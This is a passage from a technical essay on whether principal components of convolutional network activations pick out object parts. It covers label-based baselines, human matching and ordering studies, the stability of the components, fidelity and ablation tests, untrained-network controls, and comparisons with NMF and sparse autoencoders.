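Single channels are the first baseline. They need the same threshold as the components and the same number of candidates, because the best of 512 channels will usually beat the best of ten components by chance alone. If researchers also use the labels to choose which component to report for each part, the score has the same limitation as those of Wang and colleagues' clusters, because finding the detector required labels.

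The random rotations described earlier for patches also work here, if we score the rotated axes against the part labels. Doumanoglou and colleagues cite a similar test in which Bau's group found single channels easier to interpret than random bases. Single channels are therefore a harder baseline than random rotations.

With more than a thousand labels to choose from, some label will fit even a meaningless component fairly well on a given set of photographs. Choosing the label on one set and scoring it on a held-out set removes most of the resulting inflation in the score. Each photograph has to belong entirely to one set, and PCA should be fitted only on the first.

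The labels must be as fine as the parts a component is claimed to detect. PASCAL-Part outlines a cat's eyes, ears and nose separately, but Zhang and colleagues merged them into "head" for their evaluation. With the merged labels, the average channel of an ordinary VGG16 matched its best part in 49.5% of the images that contained it, and the average filter of their modified network did so in 77.0%. These figures can show that a filter responds to heads, but not that it distinguishes eyes from noses, because a filter that mixes the two would still count as a head detector. In our example, merging the labels would raise the component's precision from 0.62 for eyes to at least 0.87 for heads, and we could no longer measure the margin between eye and nose.

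## What people recognise in the components

Scores based on part labels only measure how well components match the parts annotators outlined. A person looking at the image regions may recognise something no dataset labels, such as the fold of an ear, so experiments with human viewers can identify parts that these scores miss. The results of two such experiments on principal components seem to conflict. One found PCA much harder to interpret than NMF or k-means, while the other found it easier to interpret than the network's own neurons.

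### Matching a region to a concept

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, compared PCA, NMF and k-means on the last convolutional layer of three networks. (They are a different group from Zhang, Wu and Zhu, who trained filters to match parts.) The networks were a ResNet50 and an Inception V3 trained on ImageNet, and a ResNet50 fine-tuned on the bird species of CUB-200-2011.

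For each class, the researchers computed ten directions from a matrix with one row for every position in images of that class alone. They kept the five directions with the highest weights in the network's score for the class. To illustrate each direction, they averaged its score map over each image, picked five images with high averages, and highlighted the high-scoring regions.

Participants saw a new image with one region highlighted, next to the five illustrated directions, and chose the direction that matched the region. They also described each direction in one or two words. They practised on five images and were tested on fifteen, each from a different class. In total, 157 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, completed the experiment. Each worked with only one network and one method, which gave nine groups of about 17 people.

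| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

Guessing would give 20%. NMF beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001). K-means also beat PCA on both ResNet50 networks, but not significantly on Inception V3 (p = 0.754). The paper's text claims an advantage for k-means over PCA without noting this exception, which appears in its own table. NMF's lead over k-means was significant only on Inception V3 (p = 0.019).

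The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20%, which raises the average score expected from guessing. Someone guessing on fifteen questions has about a 40% chance of being excluded, and the remaining guessers would average about 27%. PCA's results on ImageNet are therefore closer to guessing than they look. The exclusion probably removed more people from the PCA groups than from the others, so the real gap between the methods may be larger than the table shows.

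A more serious limitation is that each group saw fifteen test images and so judged only fifteen target directions. The significance tests compare participants, so they are evidence that other people would probably score similarly on these directions, but much weaker evidence of how people would score on fifteen others.

All five options came from the same class, so recognising the type of object did not help, whereas it could in the odd-one-out test by Graziani and colleagues. This makes the matching test better suited to testing for parts. Using images from a single class should also have suited PCA, but it still did badly, although the researchers left the background in the images.

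### Confident and often wrong

Participants who saw PCA directions on ImageNet reported an average confidence of 78.3% for ResNet50 and 76.0% for Inception V3, about twice their accuracy. For NMF, the averages were 77.7% and 69.3%. Confidence did not differ reliably between the three methods on either network, so participants apparently did not notice that the PCA explanations were misleading. Each participant saw only one method, however, and groups of 17 are too small to rule out modest differences.

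On birds, people who viewed PCA explanations were less confident than those who viewed NMF explanations (61.1% against 79.5%), even though PCA had its highest accuracy there. The methods received similar ratings for how understandable, satisfying, sufficient and complete their explanations were. The only significant pairwise difference in these ratings was that viewers of the bird network were more satisfied with k-means than with PCA.

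Feeling that one understands a component is therefore poor evidence that the component is clean. Anyone who names components by eye can run a small version of the matching test on a colleague, using regions from new photographs.

### How the display may have hurt PCA

Zhang and colleagues explain PCA's result with a drawing of two concepts, mouth and eyes, on two axes. NMF and k-means find directions that start at zero and point towards the concepts. PCA starts at the average activation vector, so one of its directions can point towards negative values, which the researchers consider meaningless after a ReLU.

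This is much like the earlier example in which PCA returned eye minus ear. "Meaningless" is too strong, though, because the two ends of that component separated eyes from ears perfectly. But the experiment showed participants only the high end, and someone shown only that end of the eye-minus-ear component would not have learned that it also detected ears.

The highlighting rule may have made this worse by making some PCA components look messier than they were. The researchers rescaled each score map to run from 0 to 1 and highlighted everything above 0.5, and their description suggests they did this for PCA as well as NMF. The rule works well for NMF, whose scores start at zero. On the eye-minus-ear component, however, eyes scored 2.83, ears −2.83 and background 0. In a photograph that shows both parts, rescaling moves eyes to 1, ears to 0 and background to 0.5. The background then lies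 exactly on the threshold, so a little noise would highlight about half of it along with the eyes.

Choosing the five directions by weight is also a problem for PCA, because a component's sign is arbitrary and flipping it flips the sign of its weight in the class score. If the researchers ranked the signed weights, this arbitrary sign could decide whether participants saw a component. If they ranked by absolute value, participants may have seen the end of a component that lowers the class score. NMF doesn't have this ambiguity because its directions cannot be negative.

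PCA might therefore have done better if participants had seen the two ends of each component separately, each with its own threshold, though how much better is unknown. Separate displays would not help with a component that mixes two parts at the same end, such as an eye and an ear.

### Following a component from end to end

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares principal components with neurons in AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A neuron here means one channel of a convolutional layer or one output of a fully connected layer. The comparison goes back to Dey's 2021 master's thesis, *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*.

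The researchers took one pre-ReLU activation vector from each ImageNet image and ran PCA on the vectors from all classes together. They then placed evenly spaced points along a component, between its lowest and highest values. For each point, they found the image patches whose activation vectors lay closest to it, which gave a strip of patches running from one end of the component to the other. They made similar strips for neurons.

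In Dey and colleagues' user study, 22 participants saw two versions of each strip, one in the correct order and one shuffled. They had to choose the version with a coherent transition from left to right, so guessing would be right half the time. In every layer, participants were more accurate on average with components than with neurons. The difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

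Those three layers are not the most relevant ones for part detection. A fully connected layer outputs a single vector for the whole image, so its components have no score maps and cannot locate an ear. The second convolutional layer has a receptive field of only 51 pixels, according to the formula of Araujo and colleagues. This is enough for fur, an edge or perhaps an eye in a close-up, but not for most parts in a typical photograph. The last convolutional layer has a receptive field of 163 pixels and is more likely to represent whole parts. Components also did better there, but the advantage was less clear than in those three layers.

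The way the strips are built may favour components. Along a neuron's strip, only that neuron's value changes. Suppose a layer has 100 channels with a variance of 1 each, and its first component accounts for a quarter of the total variance. Two activation vectors picked at random are then typically about 14 units apart. A strip that extends three standard deviations either side of the average covers 6 units for a channel and 30 for the component. The patches closest to the channel's strip may therefore look much the same from end to end, even if the channel is a good eye detector. Real channels often have rare, very high values that lengthen their strips, but the method still tends to favour directions with high variance. In AlexNet, a few components account for far more of the variance than the same number of neurons.

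### An earlier test with known answers

*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), an earlier workshop paper from the same group, shows how much the ranking of methods depends on the display. The researchers built a layer of 28 artificial filters that respond to stripes and differ in three known properties: the spacing of the stripes, their angle, and the order of dark and light. They then generated images for points along each direction to check which decompositions recovered these properties.

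PCA recovered the spacing and the order of dark and light, but not the angle. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent scores and does not require orthogonal directions, recovered all three. NMF, which clearly performed best in the matching experiment, recovered none, because its images showed no meaningful variation along any direction. Dey and colleagues suggest that this may be because NMF allows only non-negative values.

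The researchers also tested the first two layers of InceptionV1 for seven properties that they expected from earlier studies of its neurons, including stripe angle and contrasts such as orange against blue. With 16 components, PCA found five of the seven in the first layer and six in the second, while ICA found all seven in both. They judged the images themselves and warned of confirmation bias, since people notice a change more easily when they expect it. The 2025 experiment reduces this risk because its participants had to tell the correct order from a shuffled one.

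Stripes and colour contrasts vary continuously, often between two opposites, whereas a part such as an ear is absent from most positions in a photograph. NMF's failure on artificial stripes and PCA's partial success therefore do not show how well either method would find ears.

### Why both results can hold

| | Zhang and colleagues | Dey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to PCA | NMF and k-means | Single neurons |
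| Layers | Last convolutional layer | Every layer of AlexNet |
| Images used for PCA | One class at a time | All ImageNet classes |
| Activations | After the ReLU | Before the ReLU |
| What viewers saw | High-scoring regions | Patches along the whole range |
| Task | Match a region to one of five directions | Tell an ordered strip from a shuffled one |
| Accuracy from guessing | 20% | 50% |

The results are compatible even if the studies differed only in what they compared PCA with, because people could find NMF easier to interpret than PCA, and PCA easier than neurons. But this order may not hold in general, since components ranked below single channels in the label-based tests that Doumanoglou and colleagues ran on five other networks. Dey and colleagues limit their own advice to networks like AlexNet.

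The choice of images also affects what people recognise. PCA on all classes together is more likely to pick up differences between kinds of object or scene than differences between parts. A strip of images could run in an obvious order from animals to buildings even if the component doesn't detect any part.

Activations taken before the ReLU also suit the strips, because the low half of each strip can show their negative values. NMF needs non-negative data, so the matching experiment used non-negative activations.

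The displays probably explain much of the difference. Suppose a component has ears at one end and noses at the other, with fur in between. A strip shows the whole transition, so people can easily tell it from a shuffled version. The matching test shows only the ears, perhaps with some fur highlighted by mistake. This two-ended structure therefore helps PCA in the ordering task but can hurt it in the matching task.

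No study has tested these explanations separately. A direct test would use the same layer, images and activations for all the methods and test each set of directions with viewers in both tasks.

### Neurons against learned dictionaries

In a larger set of experiments, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with directions from CRAFT, a method based on NMF, but did not include PCA. They call such a set of learned directions a dictionary.

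The researchers recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 passed the practice and attention checks and finished in a reasonable time. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers tested 80 neurons per network, spread over many layers, and paired each with one NMF direction.

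| Network | NMF directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50, object types matched | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, object types matched | 81.5% | 77.1% |

The researchers found a flaw in the original task during the first experiment. If the weakly activating images all show monkeys, a participant can reject an image of a monkey without understanding what the neuron detects. In the later experiments, they therefore chose weakly activating images of the same or related types of object. After inspecting the trials, they judged that this only partly solved the problem.

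All three differences were statistically significant. NMF directions became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while neurons showed no reliable link between recognisability and depth. This fits the idea that deep layers combine channels to represent complex concepts, but it does not show which method finds the best combinations.

Colin and colleagues paired each neuron with one direction. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most, used NMF to find ten directions in the layer's activations for those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Each kept direction may therefore be a cleaner version of one concept in its neuron's strongest images. The experiment does not test a dictionary learned from the whole layer.

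The choice of directions also affected which network looked easier to interpret. With NMF directions, ResNet50 scored higher than VGG16 (85.1% against 81.5%), but with individual neurons the two did not differ reliably. The NMF directions in ResNet50 were spread over more channels. The researchers take this as a sign of greater superposition, which would make individual neurons a particularly poor guide to what ResNet50 represents.

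NMF also beat neurons, so outperforming them, as PCA did in AlexNet, does not make PCA a good part detector. These experiments had no PCA condition, so they don't show whether principal components would have scored closer to NMF or to the neurons.

### Recognising a region and naming a part

None of the three tasks requires a component to correspond to a part. Participants can succeed by matching a patch of lawn to other patches of lawn, ordering a strip from dark to light, or grouping photographs by their backgrounds. This scoring is appropriate if the question is whether people can recognise a visual pattern.

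A mixed component can do well in the matching task. Suppose a direction highlights eyes in three example images and collars in two, and none of the other four options shows a collar. Participants will easily match a highlighted collar to it, although the direction responds to two concepts. A clean component can also do badly if another option looks similar. If two options both show ears, someone who recognises the ear still has to guess between them and will be right half the time.

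PCA's 37.8% and 40.0% on ImageNet fall between those last two figures. Its directions may have been incoherent, or participants may have confused similar directions. In the eye-and-ear example, both components have eyes at their high end, so a highlighted eye would match either one. The accuracy figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but a table of the wrong options people chose would help. If the errors clustered on one or two options, similar directions would be the likelier cause.

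The task used by Colin and colleagues has a different weakness as a test for parts. It checks whether whole images share a visual pattern, so a direction that mixes several parts of the same animal could easily pass. The researchers define interpretability as this kind of visual coherence and do not claim to measure part detection.

The descriptions that Zhang and colleagues collected from participants come closest to a naming test. They converted each description into GloVe word vectors, which place words with related uses close together, and averaged the cosine similarity between different participants' descriptions. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, the average was 0.59 for NMF, 0.56 for k-means and 0.52 for PCA. On Inception V3, the values were 0.57, 0.53 and 0.49. The differences were not statistically significant on either network. On birds, NMF and k-means both reached 0.70 and PCA reached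 0.59, a significant difference.

These figures agree in direction with the matching results, but they are weak evidence about parts. "Dog ear" and "dog nose" would probably count as similar because they share a word, but they name different parts. Participants could also agree on "grass", which is not a part, or on a name that fits the examples but not the other image regions that activate the direction. A stricter analysis would count how often participants named the same part and then check that name against new image regions.

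*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* proposes a method that estimates whether a description fits a neuron's activations across all inputs, not only the most strongly activating ones. The method selects the most informative inputs for people to judge, which cuts the cost about thirtyfold compared with sampling all inputs evenly.

The same idea would work for one end of a component. Once people have named that end "eye", a new group could look at patches from across the range of scores and mark which ones contain an eye.

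## Whether the components are stable and matter to the network

Even if people agree that one end of a component responds to eyes, and patches from across its range confirm this, the component may appear only in that batch of photographs. The network may not use the component to classify images. An untrained network might also produce much the same heat map, because eyes are small and dark in the photograph itself. A component can pass a test for one of these problems and fail the tests for the others.

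### How far a component can turn

PCA estimates its components from a sample of activation vectors, and a new sample gives slightly different directions. Davis and Kahan published a theorem in 1970 that limits the difference. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix for all the images of interest, $\hat C$ the one computed from the sample, and $\lambda_j$ the variance along component $v_j$. In a later form that is convenient for PCA, the angle $\theta_j$ between $v_j$ and its estimate satisfies

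$$\sin\theta_j \leq \frac{2\,\lVert \hat C - C\rVert}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\ \lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})}$$

As a rule of thumb, sampling error may turn a component by about the error divided by the gap, in radians. The error is the largest change in variance along any direction, and the gap is the difference between the component's variance and the closest variance among the other components. For the first component, the closest is always the second.

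In the example where eyes and ears each cover 10% of the positions, the two variances are 1.60 and 1.28, a gap of 0.32. If eyes cover 9% and ears 11% in a new sample, the largest change in variance is 0.13, or 0.41 of the gap. The theorem allows the first component to turn by up to 54°, and it actually turns by about 19°. Eyes and ears scored 2.83 and −2.83 on this component before and now score 1.97 and −3.37, so it has changed from an even contrast between the two parts to a component that responds mainly to ears.

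When eyes cover 5% and ears 15%, the gap is 1.30, and the same one-percentage-point shift turns the components by only about 1.5°.

A small batch can easily produce a shift of one percentage point. In six photographs with 196 positions each, that is about twelve positions, which a single close-up of an ear could supply. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent images, so halving it takes about four times as many images. The gaps also tend to shrink further down the ranking, where small parts often appear, so a component for ears in fifteenth place is likely to be less stable than the object–background component in first place.

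We can measure stability directly by splitting the photographs in half, running PCA on each half and comparing the directions. All the feature vectors from a photograph have to go in the same half, because their receptive fields overlap and separating them would make the components look more stable than they are.

### A stability test on three networks

Fel and colleagues ran this kind of test on the penultimate layers of three convolutional networks. They used ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each, split each class into folds of 1,000 images, and extracted directions from each fold by PCA, NMF and k-means. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best overall one-to-one matching, to pair directions from different folds, and measured the cosine similarity of the matched directions. Lower scores in the table mean greater stability.

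| Network | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| ResNet50 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Fel and colleagues call PCA highly unstable and warn that this could undermine confidence in its concepts. Since lower stability scores are better, the score is presumably one minus the cosine similarity. If so, PCA's 0.41 corresponds to an angle of about 54° between matched components, compared with 34° for NMF and 22° for k-means.

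Changes in order cannot explain PCA's result, because the matching ignores order, but changes in sign might. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and the description of the test doesn't mention it. Suppose all twenty components in a set reappeared exactly, except with random signs. About half would have a similarity of 1 with their counterparts. The rest would have a similarity of −1, so the matching would score better by pairing each of them with the counterpart of another flipped component, at a similarity of 0. The average score would then be about 0.5, which is worse than any of PCA's results in the table. Common PCA software applies a fixed sign rule, so flips are unlikely to be this frequent, but even a few would raise the score noticeably.

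If the signs were aligned, the instability must involve more than pairs of components mixing. When two components rotate within their shared plane, each can be at most 45° from its best match, which gives a score of 0.29. Scores around 0.4 would require larger groups of components to mix, or directions outside the original set to replace some components.

The comparison also favours k-means and NMF. Both produce directions without negative entries here, so even unrelated directions can be quite similar. For instance, suppose each k-means centre for a class is the class mean, with length 3, plus a deviation of length 1 at right angles to it. Two centres with unrelated deviations still have a cosine similarity of 9/10, for a score of 0.10. That is close to the 0.07 and 0.08 in the table, although the two centres describe different clusters. Unrelated principal components have a similarity near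 0. It would be fairer to subtract the class mean from the centres before comparing them, and to report how similar the different directions within one fold are.

Two details of the data further limit the result. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training photographs per class, so the 16,000 images presumably include many crops of the same photographs, and different folds may share photographs. All three methods could be less stable on new photographs. Judging by the paper's notation, each image contributes a single vector rather than one per position, so the test does not directly measure the stability of components computed from score-map positions. The result is a good reason to distrust a component found in only one sample, but it is not a reliable measure of how much less stable PCA is than the alternatives.

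PCA is also more stable than NMF when the number of directions changes. Zhang and colleagues point out that PCA adds components one at a time, while NMF finds a new set of directions. Going from five principal components to ten leaves the first five unchanged, but an ear direction in a set of five NMF directions may change or split when the set grows to ten.

### A stable space with unstable axes

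Individual components can rotate a lot while the space they span barely changes. The stability of the space spanned by the first $k$ components depends on the gap between $\lambda_k$ and $\lambda_{k+1}$, not on the gaps among the first $k$ variances. Suppose we add an uncorrelated texture channel with a variance of 0.20 to the eye-and-ear example. The gap between the two original components is still 0.32, but the gap between the second component and the new third one is 1.08, so the plane that contains eyes and ears is much better determined than the axes within it.

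We can compare two such spaces without matching any axes. If $\hat v_1, \dots, \hat v_k$ are the components from a second sample, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(v_i\cdot\hat v_j)^2$$

The overlap between two spaces is 1 when they coincide and averages $k/c$ for random $k$-dimensional spaces in $c$ channels, or about 0.006 for three components in 512 channels. Changing the components' signs or order does not affect it. Fel and colleagues compared individual directions, so their scores do not show whether the spaces were stable.

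If the axes rotate but the space they span stays the same, a picture that shows three components as red, green and blue will still separate the ears from the fur, but in different colours. A heat map of one component, however, may go from showing ears to showing a mixture of ear and nose. The claim that a set of components distinguishes certain parts can therefore hold in new samples even when the claim that component 3 detects ears does not. The set should end at a large gap in explained variance, because if the third and fourth components explain similar amounts, they can swap order and change the space spanned by the first three.

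### High variance and influence on the output

A component that returns in every sample may still have no effect on a prediction. In ResNet50, the network averages the last feature map over all positions and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. If $w$ holds a class's weights, $b$ is its bias, and $\bar s_k$ is an image's average score on component $k$, the class score is

$$b + w\cdot\mu + \sum_k \bar s_k\,(w\cdot v_k)$$

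The last factor, $w \cdot v_k$, does not depend on the variance. Suppose a class gives a weight of 1 to both the eye channel and the ear channel. The first component, (0.71, −0.71), has 56% of the variance, but its product with (1, 1) is zero, so only the second component affects the class score. Removing the first component would turn both the eye vector (4, 0) and the ear vector (0, 4) into (2, 2). The two parts would then be indistinguishable, but the class score would not change.

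In a more natural example from Fel and colleagues, describing the activations for a photograph of a St Bernard may require a grass concept, although the network may not need the grass to recognise the dog. For ResNet50's last feature map, the formula gives a component's influence exactly. VGG16 has three further layers after its convolutions, and these treat different positions differently, so a component's influence has to be estimated for each image.

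### Fidelity of the reconstructed activations

A broader test replaces the activations with their reconstruction from a few directions and measures how closely the network's predictions match the original ones. This match is called the fidelity of the directions. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on the last feature map of the two ResNet50 networks from their matching experiment. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 bird species, they fitted PCA, NMF and k-means to the training images, with between 5 and 50 directions. They then passed reconstructed feature maps of held-out images through the rest of the network.

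They measured the share of images that kept the same predicted label, with only the top five classes as candidates. They also measured the relative error in the score of the true class. With $F(i)$ for the original score of image $i$ and $\hat F(i)$ for the score after reconstruction, this error is

$$\frac{\sum_i |F(i)-\hat F(i)|}{\sum_i |F(i)|}$$

PCA had the best fidelity on both measures. NMF was slightly worse, with the gap widening as the number of directions grew, and k-means was worst. With 30 or more directions, using the reconstructions from PCA or NMF lowered classification accuracy by 2–5%. K-means is at an obvious disadvantage because it replaces every activation vector with one of a few centres.

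PCA also has an advantage over NMF that has little to do with its components. Its reconstruction starts from the mean activation vector, while NMF has no such term. Each PCA was fitted to a single class, so this mean is the class's average activation vector, which may be enough to produce the right label without any components. The test used at least five directions, and a reconstruction from the mean alone would show how much of the fidelity comes from the components.

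The PCA directions that preserved predictions best were also the hardest for people to match to image regions. This is possible because fidelity, like reconstruction error, depends only on the space that the components span. If $V_k$ is the matrix of the first $k$ components, the reconstruction of $x$ is $\mu + V_kV_k^T(x-\mu)$. Rotating the axes within that space leaves $V_kV_k^T$ unchanged, so every prediction stays the same. High fidelity is therefore good evidence that the components together keep the information the network uses, but no evidence of what any one of them represents.

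### Removing components from AlexNet

Dey and colleagues compared how much of a layer's activity principal components and neurons capture in AlexNet. In the first fully connected layer, which has no score maps, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance. The 2,782 neurons with the highest variance, out of 4,096, were needed to account for the same share.

PCA was certain to do better in this comparison because it finds the directions of greatest variance. But the size of the difference shows that the neurons in this layer vary together in relatively few patterns.

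The researchers also removed directions cumulatively, from the highest variance to the lowest, and measured how the network's accuracy on ImageNet changed. In most layers, removing the leading components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of leading neurons. This is fairly strong evidence that AlexNet relies on the space spanned by its leading components, because PCA selects directions only by variance, and those with the highest variance could have been irrelevant to classification, like the eye-minus-ear component above.

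The evidence for individual components is weaker. Removing 42 components from the first fully connected layer removes 80% of its variance, while removing 42 neurons removes much less, so some of the extra damage probably comes from removing more of the activity. It would be fairer to compare the two after removing equal amounts of variance. Cumulative removal also shares fidelity's limitation, because removing any rotated set of axes for the same space would cause exactly the same loss.

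Testing whether the network uses a single ear component requires removing that component alone and comparing the change in class scores with the change from removing other directions of similar variance in the same space. If removing the ear component changes the scores no more than removing the others, the network may depend on the space without using that particular axis. The test can miss a component whose information is duplicated elsewhere. It can also produce activation vectors that later layers never normally receive, such as vectors with negative entries after a ReLU, and these may disturb the output for reasons unrelated to ears.

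### What an untrained network produces

A trained network's components may reflect regularities in photographs more than anything the network learned. Grass is green and fur is brown, so even random filters will tend to give them different activation vectors. PCA could then separate an animal from a lawn even if the network were untrained.

Bakken and colleagues ran their visualisation on single photographs using an untrained VGG16 with random weights. The resulting visualisations looked very different from those of the trained network, so the researchers concluded that the method is sensitive to the network's weights.

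The check rules out a method that only redraws the edges of the input, but it doesn't measure the difference. Two untrained networks with different random weights might also produce very different pictures. It would be more useful to test whether the untrained network's components separate parts less well than the trained network's, by scoring both sets of components on the same photographs, either against part labels or by how similar their top patches are.

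A study of language models shows that good scores on the trained network alone can be misleading. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia, a family of transformers with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several randomised versions, including one in which they redrew every weight matrix at random but kept the mean and variance of its trained values.

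A separate language model wrote a description of each direction, then used it to judge which words in a text activated that direction. In many settings, the description scores were similar for randomised and trained models, and measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations were often similar too. The description scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each word's input with fresh noise.

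Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each direction's activation was spread over different tokens (words or word fragments), and this did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In the randomised models it tended to stay low, so many directions responded to just one or a few tokens. A direction that responds to a single word is easy to describe, but a model needs little or no learning to produce one.

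The result does not apply directly to PCA on convolutional networks, and it does not hold for all transformers. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and they found a larger difference in their own smaller models. The image counterpart of a direction that responds to a single word might be one that responds to a single colour or a simple edge. An ear component that depends on training should respond to ears on black, white and brown animals, and its response should mostly persist when the images are converted to greyscale. A component that only tracks brown fur should not respond to ears on black or white animals.

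The best untrained control would have the same mean and variance of weights in each layer as the trained network, as in Heap and colleagues' work. Otherwise, the components could differ because of the scale of the weights rather than because of learning.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

A trained network's activations still reflect regularities in its data. The post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which are patterns in a layer's outputs, from features of the model, which the network's own computations use. It lists PCA among the methods that may find the first kind and miss the second.

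Its simplest example is a model that receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, where the point $(x, y)$ always lies on a complicated curve in the data. The model treats the numbers as independent and never uses the curve, but anyone studying its activations would find the curve in them. Similarly, dogs' ears and noses appear in regular arrangements in photographs, and a layer's activations can preserve these arrangements whether or not later layers use them.

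In a second example, ten hidden units receive a single number $x$, and the next step combines their outputs to approximate $x^2$. Only the direction given by the outgoing weights affects the output. A commenter who tried the example found two dominant principal components and explained them for the case without biases, where every activation vector is a multiple of one of two fixed vectors, one for positive $x$ and one for negative. These vectors depend only on the incoming weights, so PCA would return the same components whatever the next step computed.

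This holds for convolutional networks too. Bakken and colleagues retrained only the final layer of VGG16 on the 20 VOC classes, which left the convolutional layers unchanged. The retrained classifier had to distinguish different things, but PCA on the same photographs would have given the same components and heat maps. The components alone therefore cannot show which of these patterns a classifier uses.

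Several replies to the post defend starting from activations. One notes that a layer's activations contain all the information the model needs for its prediction. Another suggests changing a feature while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. The Apollo researchers accept that this gives some evidence of a causal role, but object that it is hard to know what the output should be after such a change, or to tell a true feature of the model from a direction close to one. They also agree that their own argument is not conclusive. The commenter on the $x^2$ example found that running PCA on the gradients instead of the activations recovers the right direction, because every gradient there is a multiple of the outgoing weights. The researchers regard this as support for their view, since gradients contain information about later computation that the activations lack.

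How much this objection matters depends on how the components are used. A stable ear component can help locate ears in photographs even if the classifier ignores it, and even if an untrained network would have produced it. But it is not enough to explain why the network called a photograph a beagle, because the component's heat map can match the ears even if the classifier never uses them.

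## Other ways to decompose the same activations

Many of PCA's contrasts and mixtures come from its constraints, and other methods use different ones. PCA, NMF, k-means and sparse autoencoders are all versions of one optimisation problem, as Fel, Lubana and colleagues show in *Archetypal SAE* (2025). With the activation vectors as the rows of $X$, the problem is

$$\min_{Z,\,D}\ \lVert X - ZD\rVert^2$$

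Each row of $D$ is a direction in channel space. Each row of $Z$ holds the weights that reconstruct one position's activation vector from those directions, so each column of $Z$ can be reshaped into score maps, as in PCA.

PCA centres $X$ and requires the rows of $D$ to be orthogonal. NMF requires every entry of $Z$ and $D$ to be zero or above. In k-means, each row of $Z$ has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. A sparse autoencoder limits how many entries in each row of $Z$ can be nonzero, and computes them with a small network. With the same number of directions, none of the other three can have a smaller error than PCA. People use them despite the larger error because their directions may be easier to interpret.

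### Parts that add and never cancel

In the two-channel example, where eyes have the activation vector (4, 0), ears (0, 4) and background (0, 0), NMF with two directions returns the eye channel and the ear channel, while PCA returns two mixtures of them. NMF can only add directions together, so (4, 0) and (0, 4) must each lie on or between its two directions. Neither direction can have a negative entry, so the two directions must be the axes. The background needs no direction of its own because its weights are all zero. A position that contains both an eye and an ear gets a high weight on both NMF directions, but it scores 0 on PCA's eye-minus-ear component.

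NMF can also separate parts that share a channel. In the example with a shared third channel, NMF with two directions returns exactly the eye and ear vectors, (4, 0, 4) and (0, 4, 4), even though they are not orthogonal.

This success depends on some positions containing only one of the parts. Suppose instead that eyes have the vector (4, 1) and ears (1, 4), because each part slightly activates the other's channel. The directions (4, 1) and (1, 4) rebuild the data perfectly, but so do the two channels and every pair in between, so the pair NMF returns depends on its random starting values. Using many directions causes another problem. With 512 directions for a 512-channel layer, the channels themselves rebuild the data perfectly, so NMF need not find anything new.

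*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) applied NMF to the last convolutional layer of VGG19, a slightly deeper version of VGG16. Its first tests used small sets of photographs, with each set taken on a single occasion, and increased the number of directions $k$ one at a time.

In photographs of a gymnast, the single direction at $k=1$ covered most of her body. At $k=2$, one direction covered her midsection and the other her limbs. At $k=3$, arms and legs separated, and at $k=4$ a new direction covered the beam. Elephants split similarly into legs, torso, back and head. Collins and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in the network's features, with limbs as a cluster inside the body cluster. NMF does not force the directions for successive values of $k$ to nest like this.

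They also tested NMF on PASCAL-Part with $k=3$, and looked at the maps for only five of about 140 images to name the three directions. In the table, they compare the resulting IoU scores with those of the best supervised method they list, which learned from part labels and used built-in assumptions about the size and symmetry of parts.

| Part | Cow, NMF | Cow, supervised | Horse, NMF | Horse, supervised |
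|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Neck and torso | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Legs | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

These are good results for a method that needs labels only to name the directions, but they are for large parts, and the evidence for small parts is much weaker. For several other classes, Collins and colleagues assigned the names automatically. They marked the top quarter of each direction's values, named the direction after every part that the marked area covered by more than half, and computed the IoU against those parts combined.

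This rule favors directions that mix several parts. On the gymnast at $k=4$, one direction covered the torso, arms and head and scored 0.33. On cats, no direction matched an eye, an ear or a nose alone at any $k$ from 1 to 4. A typical direction matched ear, eye, head and nose at once, with an IoU of 0.35. Increasing $k$ can also divide a part in ways that the labels don't cover. For motorbikes, two of the three directions matched wheels, one the top half and the other the bottom half.

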